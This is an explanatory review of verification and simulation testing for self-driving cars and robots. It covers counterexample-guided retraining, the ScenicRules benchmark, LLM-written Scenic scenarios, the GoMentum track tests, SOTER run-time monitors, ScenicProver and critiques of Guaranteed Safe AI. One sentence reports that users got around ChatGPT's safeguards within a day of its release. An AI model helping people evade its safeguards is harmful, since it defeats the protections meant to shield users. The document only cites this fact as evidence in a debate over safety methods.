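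### Does it help to train on the failures?

The idea of learning from counterexamples comes from program synthesis, where a computer writes a program to fit a specification. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes it as a dialogue between a learner, which proposes a program, and an oracle, which accepts the program or returns a counterexample.

Suppose the learner must choose a whole number k from 1 to 60 for the rule "brake when an obstacle is within k metres". It proposes 20. The oracle finds a wet road on which the car needs 34 m to stop, so the learner rules out everything below 34 and proposes 34. This continues until the oracle confirms that no counterexample exists or no candidates are left. Each counterexample removes at least one of the 60 candidates, so the process must end.

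The learner's search may never end if there are infinitely many candidate programs. Jha and Seshia proved that, in this setting, an oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample lets the learner find exactly the same classes of program as one that returns an arbitrary counterexample.

The theory assumes that the oracle's answers are correct, including its final "yes", which a falsifier can't give. A neural network also doesn't rule out candidates as the learner above does. Training on a failed image makes the right answer more likely for that image but doesn't guarantee it, and can introduce errors on images the network previously got right. The guarantees therefore don't carry over to retraining a network, and whether counterexamples help has to be tested by experiment.

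In the first experiments, reported in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues pasted pictures of cars onto road backgrounds, choosing from 36 cars and 35 backgrounds and varying properties such as position, brightness and contrast. Because their software placed the cars, they had the right answer for every picture. They added the pictures that a car detector got wrong to its training set and trained it again. The error table, which might show that many of the missed cars were white ones on forest roads, helped them find more failures of the same kind. This method worked better than the standard one of adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of existing images.

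The TaxiNet results gave the idea less support. In an appendix, Fremont and colleagues report taking the network trained on new random images, which met the rule in 82% of runs, and training it further with 20% more images. The figure rose to 85% when the extra images were also random, stayed at 82% when they came from the types of scene where cross-entropy sampling had found failures, and fell to 73% when they all showed the runway intersection.

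The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The 2018 study compared counterexamples with altered copies of old images, which contain little that is new, while the TaxiNet study compared them with fresh scenes. The 2018 study also tested a detector on single pictures, whereas TaxiNet had to steer for 30 seconds, during which one bad estimate can put the plane somewhere unfamiliar. Still, the TaxiNet comparison is closer to the choice an engineer with a simulator faces, since fresh images are very easy to generate. In that comparison, training on more varied images worked better than training on more failures. The 86% network did benefit from extra pictures of difficult places, but the researchers trained it from scratch on a full set that still covered the whole runway.

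### Ranked rules

A single rule like TaxiNet's is rarely enough on a public road, where a car may have to leave its lane to avoid hitting someone. *ScenicRules*, the 2026 benchmark, has 19 rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians down to passenger comfort. Chang and colleagues sort them into groups and rank the groups. A rule with m rules ranked below it has a weight of 2 to the power m. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together.

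In a public data set in which people had chosen the better of two drives, the ranking agreed with their choice about 81% of the time. That is close to the most one could expect, since a typical individual agreed with the group's choice only about 84% of the time. One disagreement arose when several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course.

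The benchmark has 227 scenarios, all written in Scenic. Two hundred cover ordinary driving, and the other 27 reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports filed in California. An algorithm chose the ordinary scenarios from a list of several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination left out differs from a chosen one in at most two attributes. This helps address the worry that a tester might pick only convenient scenarios, but it covers only the attributes on the list.

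Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs, one that follows a set path and one trained by trial and error. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs were counterexamples. A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, including those on comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane, so these figures are not crash rates. The types of failure are more informative. In one scenario, an oncoming car turns left across the path of the car under test. With some settings the car under test failed to yield and crashed, and with others it swerved, avoided the crash and left the road.

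### Language models as authors, and outside users

Writing hundreds of Scenic programs by hand is slow. For the near-accidents in *ScenicRules*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each summary of a collision report into a program in about 30 seconds, and most of the programs needed only small manual corrections.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works without the corrections. The team, from the Technical University of Munich and University College London, collected 123 descriptions, mostly from US crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. Their system writes a program one part at a time, looking up similar code for each part. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76% of the programs ran. Human evaluators gave those programs an average score of 76% for matching the description. The product of the two figures, which the team calls framework accuracy, was 58%. Two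 earlier methods scored about 11% with the same model.

The programs that ran scored 91% on the layout of the road but only 58% on moving objects, such as other cars and pedestrians, which are usually the point of the test. These errors are more serious than a failure to run, because a program that puts the pedestrian in the wrong place may produce a reassuring result about a situation nobody meant to test. Someone still has to check the programs for such errors.

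The choice of model also matters a great deal, though exactly how is unclear. Gao and colleagues tried five open models, and no more than 2% of the programs from any of them ran. Bauerfeind and colleagues used different descriptions and prompts, and found that the expert rating of a mid-sized open model was about 88% of the rating of GPT-4o, the best model in their comparison.

*VAST*, the Japanese system, is an outside group's use of Scenic itself. Ito and Azumi connected Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system, and tested an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic. When they placed the other car anywhere on its approach road, 10 of 25 runs produced a collision or a close call, defined by how few seconds separated the two vehicles. The count rose to 20 of 25 when they restricted the car to a band near the intersection and released it as the Autoware car approached.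 This increase required an engineer's knowledge of where the danger lay but no new search algorithm.

They then used the same scenes to test a shared map that gives the car the positions of vehicles hidden from it. With the map, collisions fell from 78% of runs to 40%. Both rates are high because the scenes were meant to be dangerous, so the reduction matters more than either one alone. Real roadside equipment would probably help less because the simulated map had no sensor errors or network delays.

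## From the simulator to the real vehicle: track tests, run-time monitors and proofs

A failure in simulation is useful to engineers only if the real car would fail in a similar way. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked whether it would by recreating simulated failures on a closed test track.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

Researchers from Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz, AAA and LG worked at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They built a digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs. Their car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then went on. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorised platform. A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian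 waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds).

The rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre but the side is only 0.95 m away, so the car can break the rule without coming close to hitting a pedestrian who is beside it.

VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, and 2% of them broke the rule. The researchers picked seven cases to drive: two that failed (F), three that passed but had neighbours that failed (M), and two that passed, as did all their neighbours (S). They drove these cases 23 times in all.

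| Case | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe were safe. The exception was a near miss in case M3, where the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

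Choosing cases this way saves a lot of track time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. If random cases failed on the track as often as in the simulator, random testing would turn up about one failure every two days.

The predictions also did better than chance. If the 23 runs were independent, a split this lopsided would come up by chance less than once in 100 times. But the runs were repeats of seven hand-picked cases. Three of those cases broke the rule at least once, including both predicted failures, and two cases picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven. The researchers also left out a second group of simulated failures, those with long waits, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

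### How far off the simulator was

Some of the scatter in the table came from the equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues used the recordings to work out the actual settings of four track runs, then simulated each run five more times.

The researchers compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. Two runs that are identical except for a one-second delay are at distance 1, and so are two that differ by 1 m at a single point. The real runs were 5 to 11 units from their simulations. Repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 units apart. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The simulated car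 turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly capture a slight uphill slope.

If the bound on this distance were small enough, an engineer could prove a rule in simulation with some extra margin and apply the result to the road, but a mismatch of 5 m is too large for a 2.5 m rule. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to produce broadly similar runs but not to support guarantees about the real car.

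The researchers also replayed the recordings to find out why the six unsafe runs went wrong. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the impact. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. These explanations are hypotheses, but if they are right, better perception would have fixed only one of the six runs. Apollo 3.5 dated from January 2019 and was the newest version the car's hardware could run.

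### Checking assumptions while driving

No simulator will include everything a car may meet. The verified-AI agenda therefore proposed working backwards from the car to what it needs from its surroundings, and Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, turns this into a precise problem. Given a system S, a model of its sensors and a specification Φ, find an assumption Ψ about the environment such that

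S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ

in every environment that could produce those sensor readings. The car must be able to check Ψ cheaply as it drives, and Ψ must fail well before Φ does, so that the car has time to react. Ψ should also be as weak as possible, since a stricter assumption than necessary would raise needless alarms.

In Seshia's example, an autonomous car travels at 20 m/s beside a lane of slow traffic, and any of five cars, A to E, might pull out in front of it. The autonomous car needs 40 m to stop. Cars C, D and E are further ahead than that, so they can't cause a crash. The assumption is that A drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and B, which is further ahead than A, at less than 0.5 m/s. The autonomous car rechecks this assumption every few milliseconds and switches to a more cautious mode if the assumption fails.

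The numbers are only illustrative, but they understate the stopping time. Seshia allows two seconds, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 m takes four, which gives B longer to drift across. Seshia wants algorithms to derive such assumptions because doing it by hand is tedious, and this error suggests it is also easy to get wrong.

One such algorithm, from a 2014 paper by Wenchao Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. In its example, car A has to keep car B in sight on a road divided into squares, while car C may cut in and block the view. The algorithm maps every way the other cars could make A lose sight of B. It then finds the set of moves to rule out that has the lowest total penalty, where each move must come at least a chosen number of steps before the failure. With a warning time of one step, it found three moves, and A alerts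 its driver if it detects any of them. Seshia acknowledges that the method doesn't scale to large problems, needs a road that can sensibly be divided into squares, and uses a highly simplified model of the sensors.

The sensors matter because a monitor can react only to what the car perceives. Before the GoMentum collision, Apollo wasn't detecting the pedestrian, so a monitor relying on Apollo's perception could not have reacted to the pedestrian either.

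### Repairing requirements that conflict

Real driving involves continuous quantities such as speed. To handle these, Seshia suggests starting from *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016). The paper addresses a common problem in automatic controller design, requirements that no controller can meet.

The method translates the requirements and the car's physics into a set of inequalities. If these have no solution, the solver returns a small group of inequalities that conflict but would not if any one were dropped. The software traces this group back to the original requirements, then looks for the smallest change to their numbers that makes a controller possible. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the repaired requirements can be met and that the change is minimal.

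In one example, two cars approach a crossing. The designer wants one car to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² and the two never to be in a 1 m box around the crossing at the same time. The other car's acceleration is fixed at 2 m/s², and no controller can satisfy both requirements. One repair shrinks the box by 26 cm along one road and 7 cm along the other. Another keeps the box the same size and lowers the minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s². The software favors the first repair because it changes the numbers less, but that repair relaxes the safety rule to keep a preference about acceleration. The method therefore lets the designer mark which requirements it may change.

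When the specification is a contract, the software can also tighten the assumptions about the environment, for instance by assuming the other car accelerates more gently. A car could then monitor that assumption on the road. Seshia notes that someone must still supply the structure of the environment model, and that the method needs more work to handle highly adversarial environments.

### SOTER: a safe controller in reserve

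Detecting a broken assumption helps only if the vehicle then has something safe to do. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, pair each untrusted controller with a safe one. The untrusted controller can be any program, including a neural network. The safe controller is usually slower, but engineers have proved that it keeps the robot inside a safe region. A monitor runs once every Δ seconds and applies two rules:

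- If the untrusted controller is in charge, and any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- If the safe controller is in charge, and the robot has reached a smaller "safer" region, switch back.

An example with invented numbers shows why the monitor looks 2Δ ahead. Suppose a drone flies at up to 5 m/s, can stop instantly, and has a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds, so it can travel 0.5 m between checks. If the monitor looked only 0.1 seconds ahead, it would detect no danger when the drone was 0.6 m from a wall. By the next check, the drone could be 0.1 m away. The monitor would then switch to the safe controller, but that controller might not run for another 0.1 seconds, and by then the drone could have hit the wall. If the monitor looks 0.2 seconds ahead, it switches at 0.6 m and the drone stops in time.

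Desai and colleagues proved that a robot that starts safely never leaves the safe region if three conditions hold:

- both controllers run at least once every Δ;
- the safe controller, started anywhere in the safe region, stays in it;
- from the safer region, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except the range of commands it can issue. A fourth condition requires the safe controller to eventually return the robot to the safer region. This condition isn't needed for safety, but it ensures that the faster, untrusted controller is used again.

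The researchers used SOTER to build a surveillance drone with three protected parts. The first planned a path, using a standard algorithm with bugs the researchers had inserted, and the second followed that path. The third monitored the battery and landed the drone if the worst possible drain over the next 2Δ could leave too little charge to land. The drone finished a short course in 14 seconds with SOTER switching between an untrusted controller and a safe one. It took 24 seconds with only the safe controller and 10 seconds with only the untrusted one, with which it could hit obstacles.

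In a longer simulation, the drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours. Untrusted controllers flew it for more than 96% of the time, and safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the safe controller in time. This broke the first condition of the proof, so the theorem, though still correct, didn't apply to the software flying the drone. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. They also simplified the problem by assuming fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind and accurate estimates of the drone's position.

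In the follow-up *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues brought the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used robotics platform, and tested it on several simulated robots at once.

### ScenicProver: proving part and testing the rest

A monitor works while the vehicle is moving, but a manufacturer also needs evidence before selling the vehicle. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) combines proofs and simulation in one argument. Each component gets an assume-guarantee contract, and the tool calculates what the contracts together imply. Pacti, a program for manipulating contracts, does much of that calculation. Its developers include Seshia and Murray, VeHICaL's lead at Caltech.

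The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. If two of the readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, the middle one is too. The radar's maker guarantees that accuracy when the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's maker guarantees it when there is no rain or snow. Both guarantees apply in 35% of the scenarios.

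For that 35%, Vin and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the distance estimate is accurate if the guarantees hold. They could then spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. They also proved that the control software brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short.

ScenicProver combines contracts by assuming the worst case, in which their failures never overlap. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. After eight hours of simulation, the bound for the distance estimate was 95.59%. With an assumed 99% for the brakes, the bound for the whole car was 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues compared this with what they describe as testing the system as a whole, which reached 91.55%.

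That comparison has two problems. The baseline didn't really test the whole car, because its printed results show that it also tested only the distance estimate and made the same assumption about the brakes. The difference was that it didn't use the sensor makers' guarantees.

The distance estimate was accurate in 93.88% of the baseline's valid runs. In the combined analysis, which counts the proved scenarios as passes, the figure was 96.43%. Both figures estimate the same probability, but they differ by about five standard errors. One possible reason is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes violates the guarantee that the proof assumes. If so, most of the improvement comes from assuming that some failures can't happen, rather than from better use of simulation time.

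The braking example also assumes that the speedometer is exact, that the car starts from rest at a sufficient distance, and that both cars stay within limits on speed and acceleration. The "camera" is the true distance plus random noise, so the example contains no neural network.

The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, gives a cleaner comparison. The proofs covered 53% of scenarios, again assuming that the sensors and motors performed as specified. No simulation failed under either method, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81% because the same eight hours yielded more evidence. The Lean proofs for the braking example took significant time to write by hand, but Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them. Vin and colleagues call both case studies simplified, and leave a real industrial system and the gap between simulation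 and reality to future work.

### A proof about a model

Critics of formal methods in AI safety object that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. They aim this mainly at *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that covers AI systems in general. Seshia is one of its 17 authors, and the paper lists the verified-AI agenda among its central examples. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. These are close to the E, Φ and verification of Seshia's scheme.

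Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. Experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a million safe miles are weak evidence of safety if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds replies that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data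 would be very hard to get. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A later post defending the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knows of.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The SOTER results support this, since the researchers could trace all 34 crashes to a single stated condition. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of a superhuman planner, but it doesn't give engineers the model of pedestrians they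 need now.

They also reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With ε at 0.1%, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only 37%.

Someone also has to find ε, which takes real-world measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues cite two 2020 papers by Fremont and colleagues on aircraft and self-driving cars, apparently the TaxiNet and GoMentum studies, as examples of adequate world models built by hand. But the GoMentum researchers found their simulator too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car, even though they had scanned the road and chosen the pedestrian's every move.
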